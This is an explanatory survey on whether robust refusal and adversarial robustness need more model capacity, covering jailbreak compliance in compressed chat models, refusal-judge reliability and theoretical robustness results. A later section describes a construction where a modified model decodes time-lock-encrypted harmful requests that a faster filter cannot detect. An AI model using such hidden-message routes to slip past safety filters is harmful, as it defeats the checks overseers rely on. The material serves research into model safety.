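# Does robust safe behaviour need more model capacity than the underlying task?

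## What it means for safe behaviour to need more capacity

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Its capacity is the range of functions it can represent, and a network with more weights generally has more capacity. Since at least 2017, researchers have suspected that resisting an adversary, someone who picks inputs to make the network fail, takes more capacity than doing the same task on ordinary inputs. They first studied this in image classifiers. The question now also concerns chat models, because companies shrink them to fit phones and laptops, and a model might lose its safe behaviour before it loses anything that users notice.

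Llama-3.2-3B is a chat model of about three billion weights that Meta (2024) released for phones and other small devices. Like most chat models, it generally refuses harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave it 562 plainly worded harmful requests, and it complied with 6.4% of them. It complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The two sets contain different requests, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the jailbreak wording. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave a copy of this model with 4 bits per weight the same 400 requests twice, first plain and then wrapped in published jailbreak text. Compliance rose from 10.6% on the plain requests to 53.8% on the wrapped ones.

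Phones run copies of this kind. Three billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while a typical 4-bit copy takes up about 1.7. Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) presents official 4-bit builds for Android phones, and Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a build of the small Gemma 4 E2B that needs about 1 gigabyte. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) complains that developers mostly run their safety tests on the full-precision original and assume the results hold for the compressed build. Kaya's 4-bit copy complied with 4.4% of the plain requests and 34.8% of the jailbreaks. It refused more often than the original, though other compressed copies refuse less often.

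### Parameters, bits and computation

Most studies measure capacity by the number of parameters. Some multiply that by the bits per weight, on the thought that a weight with only two possible values cannot carry as much as one with thousands. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, put the two on one scale. They trained language models from scratch with compressed weights and fitted the formula

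$$L = \frac{a}{(N \cdot \mathrm{eff})^{b}} + \frac{c}{D^{d}} + e$$

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and eff the worth of one compressed parameter relative to a 16-bit one. The remaining letters are constants. They found eff to be 0.923 at 4 bits, 0.702 at 2 bits and 0.466 at 1 bit. Setting half the weights to zero gave 0.871. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, showed that one can predict this worth from how accurately a storage format reproduces random numbers, before training anything.

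By that measure, a 4-bit copy of a three-billion-weight model has about the same capacity as 2.8 billion ordinary weights. If only this kind of capacity mattered, the copy should behave roughly like a model 8% smaller, a small difference compared with the gaps between released model sizes. But the figure applies to models trained in compressed form, whereas Kaya rounded a finished model. It also concerns text prediction in general, and refusal may not follow the same pattern.

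Capacity can also mean computation per answer. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied models that apply one block of weights several times in a row, so an operator can halve the computation without changing the weights. When one such model, with 1.4 billion parameters, ran at half its usual depth, its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 77.5% to 69.2%, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. Computation can also be varied in models that write out their reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that longer reasoning protected small open models against some attacks but made them more vulnerable when the attacker could read the reasoning.

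Each kind of study varies something different, and usually something else moves along with it.

| Kind of study | What the researcher varies | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Parameters, or another measure of a function's complexity | Nothing, but the task is often artificial |
| Training experiments | Parameters | Little, if data and method stay fixed |
| Comparisons of released models | Parameters | Training data, safety training, serving software |
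| Quantization tests | Bits per weight | The particular pattern of rounding errors |
| Pruning tests | Parameters that remain | Any retraining afterwards |
| Distillation tests | Parameters of the new model | Its training data and its teacher |
| Tests of depth or reasoning length | Computation per answer | Length and fluency of the text |

### The task and its robust version

"More capacity than the task" means little until one says which task. For an image classifier this is easy: the task is to label ordinary pictures, and the robust version is to label them correctly when an adversary may alter each one within a set limit. The share of pictures that the classifier still gets right is its robust accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the robust task as

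$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for a change from the permitted set S, and L for the classifier's error. The inner part looks for the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. Training that alternates between the two is called adversarial training. The same paper gives a geometric reason to expect adversarial training to need more capacity. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the small squares of permitted changes around them. In that case, a boundary that avoids every square has to bend more.

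For language models, "the task" can mean two things. It can mean general capability, such as solving maths problems or recalling facts, and the robust version is then to keep doing this under hostile input. It can also mean refusing undisguised harmful requests, and the robust version is then to refuse disguised ones too. Llama-3.2-3B mostly refuses undisguised harmful requests but often fails to refuse disguised ones, a comparison that uses only the second meaning. Azizi and colleagues compared refusal with maths, which uses both meanings. The result of that kind of comparison depends a good deal on the capability chosen. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 84% of its score on knowledge questions after one form of pruning but only 40% on reasoning. If its refusal rate fell by a third, refusal would seem more fragile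 than knowledge but less fragile than reasoning.

A definition of robust refusal must also require the model to answer harmless requests. Otherwise, a program that answers every prompt with the same apology would qualify, since it resists every jailbreak, and it needs almost no capacity. Telling harmful requests from harmless ones when they are disguised might take a lot of capacity. Azizi and colleagues therefore report a refusal gap, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, which is zero both for a model that always refuses and for one that never does.

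### Three claims to keep apart

The strongest claim, which concerns representation, is that some setting of a small network's weights gives the plain behaviour but no setting gives the robust one. Only a proof can fully establish this, because an experimenter who fails to find suitable weights may have searched badly. One counterexample refutes it for a given size and task, even if the small network learned by copying a large one instead of being trained from scratch.

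The second claim is that suitable weights exist but ordinary training does not find them. If so, a different training method should recover the behaviour in a network of the same size, and Azizi and colleagues report such a case. Standard safety training made their model safe at a single loop only by making it refuse 86.5% of harmless requests. When they applied the same training at randomly chosen depths, the refusal gap at one loop was 0.399, compared with 0.118 under standard training. The number of weights and the computation were unchanged. Evidence against the second claim would be a size at which every method fails, however long the training, while the same methods succeed on larger networks. That pattern would support the first claim without proving it. Many results fit both claims, including the early finding by Mądry and colleagues that small networks trained against a strong adversary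 gave every image the same label.

The last claim, which concerns only compression, is that rounding or deleting weights disturbs a network in ways that may disrupt refusal even when the smaller format has ample capacity for it. Signs of this would be copies with equal bits per weight that behave differently, shifts towards more refusal as well as less, and repairs that add no bits. Kaya devised a more direct test, which shuffles the rounding errors, reverses their sign or replaces them with random noise of equal size, then adds the result to the original 16-bit weights. The resulting models still have 16 bits per weight, so a lack of bits cannot explain any change in their behaviour. It would be evidence against the claim if refusal fell further with every bit removed, fell under every rounding method, and did not recover after retraining in the compressed format.

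More than one of these claims can hold for the same model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the first two claims concern the original's 45.0% compliance, and the third concerns the drop to 34.8% in the 4-bit copy.

### How compression changes a network

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few values. MLX, the library Kaya used, splits each row of weights into groups, normally of 64. It finds the smallest and largest weight in each group and divides the range between them into equal steps. At 4 bits there are 15 steps, which gives 16 levels. MLX then replaces each weight with the number of the nearest level. For example, if a group of five weights runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the step is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05.

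| Original weight | Steps above −0.30 | Stored level | Weight when read back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| −0.12 | 3.6 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.02 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.19 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.20 | +0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15.0 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The file must also store each group's step and smallest weight, at 16 bits each. Spread over 64 weights, this adds half a bit per weight, so "4-bit" here means 4.5 bits. The rounding error can't exceed half a step, which is 0.025 in the example. With 8 bits and 255 steps, the limit drops to about 0.0015. A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the top value were 1.20, the step would double to 0.10 for all five weights. This is one reason to use smaller groups, such as the groups of 32 in Meta's phone builds. In Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya measured a rounding error of about 9% of the size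 of a typical weight matrix.

Kaya rounded a finished model. Developers can also simulate the rounding during further training so that the weights adapt to it, which is called quantization-aware training. Meta did this for one set of its phone builds, adding a round of fine-tuning under simulated rounding and then two more training stages. These builds differ from the original model in both training and precision, so a change in refusals could come from either.

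Pruning removes parts of a model. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), a survey, distinguishes unstructured pruning, which deletes single weights by size or importance, from structured pruning, which deletes entire neurons or layers and so makes the model run faster on ordinary chips. Unstructured pruning by size would turn the 0.02 and the −0.12 in the table into zeros and leave the other three weights unchanged. Structured pruning usually does enough damage that developers retrain the model afterwards.

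They often retrain by distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training pushes the student's probabilities towards those. If the teacher gives one token 70% and another 20%, the student learns both figures, whereas ordinary text would show it only the token that came next. But the student learns these probabilities only on the text in the training run, so if the run contains few harmful requests, the student has few refusals to imitate.

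The "original" model in Kaya's comparison, the opening example, had already been compressed before anyone rounded it. According to the Llama 3.2 model card that NVIDIA hosts, Meta used pruning and then distillation to make the 1B and 3B models, with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters as teachers.

### How researchers measure refusal

A tester sends the model a list of harmful prompts and decides whether each reply does what the prompt asked. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain the harmful answer or, for an image classifier, the share that produce a wrong label. Early studies searched the replies for stock phrases of apology. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, criticises this method because a reply without an apology can still contain nothing useful. Most researchers now use a second language model, called the judge, to decide.

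Automated judges make mistakes, and their error rates vary. Mu compared six of them with human labels. On a set of 400 replies, the best judge agreed with people 92.3% of the time. On a harder set that excluded outright refusals, human labellers confirmed only 64.7% of the attacks that one widely used judge marked as successful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three chat models as judges on 596 labelled replies, and they caught between 6% and 65% of the truly harmful ones. The same replies can therefore yield very different attack success rates, depending on the judge.

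Judge errors can distort a comparison of model sizes. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The measured compliance rate would be 6.7% for a model that truly complies 2% of the time and 47.5% for one that complies 50% of the time, so a 25-fold difference would shrink to a sevenfold one. Real judges may shrink or exaggerate the difference. Across twelve models, Pal found that agreement between judge and human fell almost in step with rising attack success, so the measurements are worst for the small models, which matter most to this question.

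Refusals of harmless requests, or over-refusals, need to be counted separately. In Kaya's test, the original Llama-3.2-3B refused 17.2% of 250 safe requests, and its 4-bit copy refused about as many. When harmless requests were written in the style of a jailbreak, the original refused 9.5% and the copy 15.2%. Kaya had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that the copy complied with fewer jailbreaks at least partly because it refused more prompts in that style, whether or not they were harmful.

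Compression can break a model's language, and a garbled reply is neither a refusal nor help. A broken model looks dangerous if every reply without an apology counts as compliance, but excellent if every harmless reply counts as safe. As a control, Azizi and colleagues cut an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model down to a quarter of its layers. It solved none of the maths problems and scored only 4.7% for compliance with harmful requests, but it was also scored as refusing 99% of harmless ones. For their main results, they discard repetitive text before scoring and report how much remains. Pal counts confused replies separately, as a sign of unreliability, and they made up 17.4% of the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B's replies to wrapped requests. How such replies are scored can change a conclusion about model size. When Pal subtracted them all from the successes, the rate for Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion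 parameters, fell from 25.4% to 16.2%, about level with a 70-billion-parameter Llama at 15.3%.

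## Constructed tasks where a robust classifier must be more complex

The claim about representation needs a proof, and proofs are easiest for tasks designed for the purpose. Nakkiran (2019) designed two such tasks in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. The paper addresses why training produced classifiers that did well on ordinary images, and even on images with random noise, but badly on images that an adversary had altered. Nakkiran rejects the explanation that robust classifiers don't exist, because people seem to classify images robustly.

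That leaves three explanations. There may be too little data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task where robust learning takes many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or type of model. There may be plenty of data but no fast algorithm that finds a robust classifier. Or the classifiers being searched may all be too simple to be robust. Only the last explanation concerns capacity, and as far as Nakkiran knew, nobody had yet proved an example of it.

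### Rounding before adding

In Nakkiran's first task, the label is +1 or −1, and the input is a list of numbers that are each +1 or −1. Each number independently matches the label with probability 0.51, so a single number predicts the label barely better than chance. Suppose the list has 40,000 numbers, as many as the pixels in a 200-by-200 greyscale image. When the label is +1, their sum averages 800, with a standard deviation of 200. The rule "answer +1 if the sum is positive" is then wrong only when the sum is at least four standard deviations below its average, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

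Now suppose an adversary can change each number by up to 1/2. Lowering every number by 1/2 takes 20,000 off the sum and turns a typical sum of 800 into −19,200, so the rule is wrong almost every time. Random changes of up to 1/2 mostly cancel out, so they raise the error rate only to about 6 in 100,000.

Adding up the inputs and checking the sign is a linear rule, the simplest kind of classifier. Other linear rules could use fewer of the numbers:

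| Numbers the rule adds up | Correct on ordinary inputs | Correct when an adversary may shift each number by 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | practically 0% |
| 40,000 | 99.997% | practically 0% |

A rule that uses more of the numbers is more accurate, but it also gives the adversary more numbers to exploit. Nakkiran proves such a trade-off for every rule that adds up some of the numbers and ignores the rest. The guarantee is weaker for linear rules with arbitrary weights, where every rule fails on at least about 11% of inputs at a perturbation of 1/2.

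A slightly more complex rule avoids the trade-off. It first rounds each number to +1 or −1 and then adds. A +1 that the adversary has lowered to 0.5 goes back to +1, so accuracy under attack is again 99.997%. A neural network can do this rounding with two extra units per input. If each unit connects only to its own input, the network needs about 240,000 weights, compared with 40,000 for the linear rule.

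Capacity matters here, but the extra amount needed is modest. Nakkiran grants that readers may find the example unsatisfying because the robust rule is just the simple one with its input cleaned up. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) gives a somewhat less trivial example in an appendix, where a linear rule is accurate but a robust one needs a higher-degree polynomial.

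### A fragile shortcut beside a hard computation

In Nakkiran's second task, the gap is exponential. The input is a random string z of n bits and one extra number. The label is g(z), where g is a function that maps any n-bit string to a single bit. The extra number is 0.1 if the label is 1 and 0 otherwise, so an ordinary classifier can use it to predict the label without error. But an adversary who may shift each number by 0.1 can erase this signal, and a robust classifier then has to compute g(z) from z.

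Nakkiran chooses a g that no algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing unless it runs for a time exponential in n. A function with randomly chosen outputs meets this condition. It has no pattern, so the only general way to compute it is to look the answer up in a table, which for n = 100 has about 10³⁰ entries. A classifier with that table would always be right, since the bits of z can still be read after a shift of 0.1. Without it, any network of feasible size does little better than a coin toss under attack. A small network can therefore represent the plain behaviour for this task but not the robust one. Nakkiran calls the extra number an "easy but fragile" feature.

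Changing g makes a robust classifier for the same task hard to learn rather than large. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) replaces the random function with a pseudorandom one, a short program containing a secret key, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. It also encodes the string with an error-correcting code, so that the right answer survives changes to an eighth of the bits. A fairly small classifier with the key built in is robust. But if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most cryptography relies), no efficient training algorithm can find such a classifier from examples.

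An experimenter would find it very hard to tell these two tasks apart. Ordinary training succeeds on both, and every feasible attempt at robust training fails on both at every practical network size. Yet the networks lack the capacity for robust classification in only one of the tasks.

### Fitting the training points and classifying new ones

Tasks built from random functions and secret keys are very unlike classifying pictures. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study a more natural-looking task, in which two classes of points lie in d-dimensional space with a minimum distance between any two points of different classes. They ask how many parameters a network needs for each of two goals that people often treat as one.

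The easier goal is to label N training points correctly, along with everything in a small ball around each. If each input consists of d numbers, about Nd parameters are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Li and Li (2023) describe such a network in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. It combines an ordinary classifier with one local correction for each training point. Each correction uses roughly d weights to measure the input's distance from its training point, and imposes that point's label if the distance is small. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so Nd is about 154 million, which is a routine size for a network.

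The true requirement may be lower. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, relate it to a ratio ρ, the permitted change divided by half the gap between the classes. When ρ is below 1/(5N√d), robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, about √N in both cases. For a dataset with CIFAR-10's dimensions, that threshold is about 7 in 100 million. The requirement rises for larger ρ. At ρ = 0.3, some dataset of that shape requires a fully connected network whose first layer has at least 277 units, and so about 850,000 weights. Kim and colleagues can establish an earlier lower bound by Li and colleagues, √(Nd), only for ρ very close to 1, where the balls of permitted changes around points from opposite classes nearly touch.

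Being robust on new points from the same classes is harder, and it is what anyone deploying a classifier wants. Li and colleagues prove that the number of parameters this requires can grow exponentially with d, even if a hyperplane separates the two classes.

The proof uses a square grid of points on a level sheet of paper, with each point shifted slightly above or below the sheet in any pattern. The raised points form one class and the lowered points the other. The sheet separates the classes, so a linear rule labels every point correctly. Points of different classes are also well apart, because they occupy different grid positions. But every point lies so close to the sheet that an adversary can push it through. A robust classifier must therefore store a label for each grid position instead of using height, so its boundary has to bend up and down between neighbours of different classes.

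With ten positions along each axis, a d-dimensional version has 10ᵈ⁻¹ grid positions, and each can go up or down independently. Networks with few parameters cannot produce enough different labellings to match all these patterns, so for some pattern, every network below a certain size must fail on a fixed share of the inputs. In this example, that size grows like 10 to the power (d−1)/6, which exceeds 10⁵⁰⁰ for 3,072 dimensions. A plain linear classifier for the same points needs about 3,000 weights, and a fast algorithm can learn it.

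Li and Li extend the result from classes that a plane separates to classes that some network of moderate size can separate, and they connect it to a common observation. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network typically labels more than 80% of unaltered new pictures correctly but only about 50% under attack, although it can be close to perfect under attack on its training pictures. If memorising the training pictures robustly takes little capacity and true robustness takes a great deal, training would lead to memorisation. The pattern fits that account, but a shortage of data would produce it too.

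### Whether well-separated classes are enough

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same kind of gap than Li and colleagues did two years later. They measured the gap in four image datasets, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and the distance between two images defined as the largest difference at any one pixel.

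| Collection | Usual limit on the adversary | Closest training pictures with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

They first removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images from the last two datasets. In every dataset, the gap between classes is at least three times the usual limit on perturbations, so an adversary who stays within that limit can't turn an image from one class into an image from another.

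They then prove that a gap guarantees a robust classifier. Call the classes A and B and the gap 2r, and let

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, B) - \mathrm{dist}(x, A)}{2r}$$

where dist is the distance from x to the nearest member of a class. The classifier answers A when f is positive. For any x in A, the distance to A is zero and the distance to B is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. If an adversary moves x by a distance s, each of the two distances changes by at most s, and f by at most s/r. In other words, the function's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, is 1/r. The answer can't flip until the adversary has moved x by r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, and a change of 0.031 leaves f at about 0.71 or more.

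The formula does not show that a neural network can label pictures robustly, so Yang and colleagues tested this by including the test pictures in the training data for some networks. On CIFAR-10, such a network labelled 99.99% of the test pictures correctly under attack, compared with 41.8% for the same architecture given the same kind of robust training without the test pictures. The network therefore had enough capacity to label those particular pictures robustly. But labelling a fixed set of pictures is the easier of the two goals, and about Nd parameters are enough for it. The result does not show whether a network of that size could be robust on pictures it had never seen.

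Li and colleagues accept that the smooth function f exists, but reply that a network may need to be very large to represent it. Computing f requires the distance to the nearest member of each class, including members that no dataset contains. If the classes have complicated shapes, a network may need exponentially many parameters to approximate f. Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust accuracy comes from this limit on what networks can express, whereas Yang and colleagues attribute it to the training methods.

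Neither side has shown that its case holds for real images. Yang and colleagues have some evidence that training is part of the problem. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, adds no weights. With one robust training method, it raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN, though most of the shortfall remained.

The exponential bounds also become much weaker if pictures occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Li and colleagues consider data on a k-dimensional manifold, a curved surface inside the larger space. A number of parameters roughly exponential in k is then enough, and for some classes it is also necessary. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels, they cite work that puts k near 10. Their lower bound in this case is, apart from an unspecified constant,

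$$\left(2\epsilon\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}$$

where 2ε is the gap between the classes. With d = 784, k = 10 and the measured MNIST gap of 0.737, the expression comes to about 0.0001. Unless the constant is enormous, that rules out no network at all. For digits, at least, the theorem gives little reason to think that robustness must be expensive.

### Filters that run faster than the model they guard

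The proofs so far concern a classifier that resists changes to its own input. Companies also place separate classifiers in front of language models to block harmful prompts, and these filters usually do much less computation than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that in some cases a filter must fail because it does less computation than the model. Capacity here means running time, and the number of weights doesn't directly matter.

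In this setting, the filter's developers may send the model prompts while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. It should accept innocent prompts with high probability, and it must run much faster than the model. According to the theorem, for any model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a modified model that answers nearly all innocent prompts exactly as before. There is also a source of harmful prompts for the modified model that no fast filter can reliably tell from innocent ones.

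The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve, because the steps must be done one after another and extra processors don't help. Ball and colleagues use a version that involves repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can find the answer without doing every squaring, but as far as anybody knows, everyone else has to do them all in order.

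The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the puzzle's solution unlocks it, then hides the encrypted text in a prompt that looks like any other from the innocent source. The modified model is built to look for such a message, solve the puzzle and act on the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the encrypted text looks random. As in Nakkiran's second task, the input contains all the evidence, but extracting it takes a long computation.

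This has little bearing on the harmful prompts that people actually write. In a plain harmful request, the user says in readable language what they want, and published jailbreaks work on models that nobody has modified to decode anything. An unmodified model would treat the constructed prompts as innocent. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but they answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones, such as a flaw in Ethereum contracts that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

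The theorem also requires a very large difference in speed. If the model takes time t, the filter's time must grow more slowly than t raised to some power below 1, which the proof doesn't specify. If that power were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would rule out only filters that take far fewer than a million. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that takes a tenth of the model's time, so it doesn't rule out the small guard classifiers that companies use. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) attributes many jailbreak failures to the difference in computation between filter and model and cites Ball and colleagues in support, but their proof doesn't establish this.

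Ball and colleagues also show that even filters slower than the model can be defeated, for instance when the attacker and the modified model share a secret key. The filter fails because it doesn't have the key, and no realistic amount of extra capacity would help, so these results aren't evidence that safety needs capacity.

### From constructed tasks to natural ones

These theorems prove that some task, dataset or model with the stated property exists, but not that recognising animals or refusing harmful requests is such a task. Nakkiran considers an exponentially hard g unlikely to occur in nature and suggests a milder version, in which g is merely too hard for networks of some particular size. That version would matter a great deal in practice, but someone would have to find such a function in a real task.

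The grid argument has a similar weakness, because it depends on labels that vary independently from one position to the next. Labels for pictures are far more regular, since a cat that moves slightly or stands in better light is still a cat. A network can use one rule for many such cases instead of storing a label for each. Nobody has derived how much capacity this saves.

For image classification, a shortage of training data is also a serious alternative to insufficient capacity as an explanation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data. Both data and capacity may well be insufficient, in which case enlarging only the network would bring limited gains.

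The remaining explanation is that robust classifiers exist but are too hard to learn. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task where this is true would yield a one-way function, which is enough to build secret-key encryption. They would be surprised if ordinary image recognition yielded cryptography, so they suggest that where an efficient robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can also find it, even if nobody has discovered that algorithm yet. However, their definition of "hard to learn" is demanding, since it requires a single method of attack to defeat every classifier that can be learned efficiently.

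Their argument doesn't affect the capacity explanation. Their example of a task with no efficient robust classifier uses no cryptography, so finding such a task in nature would not have the same surprising consequence. Also, "efficient" in this theory means any running time that grows polynomially with input size, so a network a hundred times larger counts as equally efficient. But for a company choosing between models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, a factor of about 23 decides whether the model fits on a phone.

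## The law of robustness

The proofs so far rely on tasks designed so that robustness requires extra capacity. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) did not need such a task in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They proved that if training labels contain random noise, a network that fits the noise smoothly, meaning with a small Lipschitz constant, needs many times more parameters than one that just fits it. The theorem covers every setting of the weights, however they were found, so it supports the claim about representation. But it applies only to the training examples, and labelling those robustly is the easier of the two goals that Li and colleagues distinguish.

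### What the theorem assumes

Take n training examples, each with d input numbers and a label between −1 and 1, and a model with p parameters and Lipschitz constant L. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here σ² is the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label for a given input, and ε is the amount by which the model's mean squared training error falls below σ². The bound holds with high probability over the draw of the training data, for all models of the given kind at once, under these assumptions:

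- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the labels contain some noise.
- The model's training error is at most σ² − ε, so it has fitted part of the noise.
- No parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d, and a small change to the parameters changes the outputs by a limited amount.
- The inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do.
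- The dimension d is large compared with L²σ²/ε². One can drop this assumption and lose only a factor of σ in the bound.

Isoperimetry says that a smooth function of many variables is nearly constant. For any function f with Lipschitz constant L, and any t,

$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

where c is a constant of the distribution. Gaussian inputs satisfy this with c = 1 if one scales them to a typical length of 1, and points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube satisfy it too. With 3,072 dimensions and L = 1, the output typically strays from its average by only about 0.02.

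On this scale, two random inputs lie about 1.4 apart, so a function that labels them −1 and 1 must have an L of at least 1.4. A small model must have a much larger L. Suppose a model perfectly fits labels that are pure noise on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. Ignoring constants, a model with 50,000 parameters has an L of at least 55, which means that somewhere its output changes at least 55 times as fast as its input. The lower bound falls to 10 with 1.5 million parameters, and to 1 only with nd parameters, or 154 million.

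### Why a small model cannot fit noise smoothly

Suppose the labels are coin flips between −1 and 1, and a function f is chosen before seeing the data. Isoperimetry keeps its outputs close to their average, and that average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. Ignoring constants, f then outputs +1 on a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). With 3,072 dimensions and L = 10, that is about 5 in 10¹⁴. Roughly half the examples have the label +1, and f must output +1 on all of them, so it fits all the data with probability about exp(−nd/L²).

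A training run can choose among many functions. If there are N of them, the chance that at least one fits is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

$$P(\text{at least one fits}) \;\lesssim\; N\,e^{-nd/L^2}$$

This is negligible unless log N is at least about nd/L². We can count the functions a network can represent by laying a fine grid over its parameters. If each of the p parameters has k distinguishable values, then N is kᵖ and log N is p log k. So p log k must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law, up to a logarithmic factor.

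Real models rarely fit their labels exactly, so the full proof splits each label into a predictable part and noise. It shows that the outputs of any model with an error below σ² must correlate with the noise. The same counting argument then limits how strongly a smooth function's outputs can correlate with it.

The counting argument also explains why the law assumes a limit on parameter size. Without one, a single parameter could index a list of all smooth functions, so the number of parameters would not restrict which of them a model could represent. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network whose enormous weights let it violate the law.

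For two-layer networks, the limit on weight size is mostly unnecessary. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured a floor of √(n/m) for a two-layer network with m neurons and weights of any size. Each neuron has about d weights, so n/m is about nd/p. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) proved the conjecture for bounded weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removed that restriction, up to a logarithmic factor, for the common type of neuron whose response consists of straight pieces. Each such neuron creases the function along a flat boundary. Creases along different boundaries cannot cancel, so a sharp crease always produces a steep slope, and huge weights give a smooth function no extra freedom.

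### Why nd parameters are enough

The bound is nearly the best possible. On a high-dimensional sphere, random training points almost certainly lie at least a distance of 1 apart, unless there are enormously many of them. One can therefore centre a smooth bump on each point, as high as the point's label and fading to zero at a distance of 1. The sum of the bumps fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d. This function takes n(d+1) parameters, which are the d coordinates and the label of each point. With fewer parameters, one can first project the points onto p/n dimensions and build the bumps there. The projected points lie closer together, so the bumps are steeper, and L is about √(nd/p), in line with the lower bound.

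This construction memorises the training data, much like Li and Li's network with one correction per training point, and there is no reason to expect it to label new pictures well. A network with nd parameters also does not automatically become smooth in training. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which one kind of simplified network stays non-robust at every size, while another becomes robust at about nd parameters.

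### Predictions for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real image datasets, but call the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is 47 million. Digits fill only a small part of this 784-dimensional space, so Bubeck and Sellke replace 784 with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives an estimate of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

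The old rule of thumb, one parameter per training example, predicts about 60,000 parameters. Whether the law is more accurate depends on which point in the experiment counts as robust. The network with 3 million parameters falls inside the law's predicted range, but the jump at 200,000 parameters is slightly closer to the old rule's prediction than to the law's.

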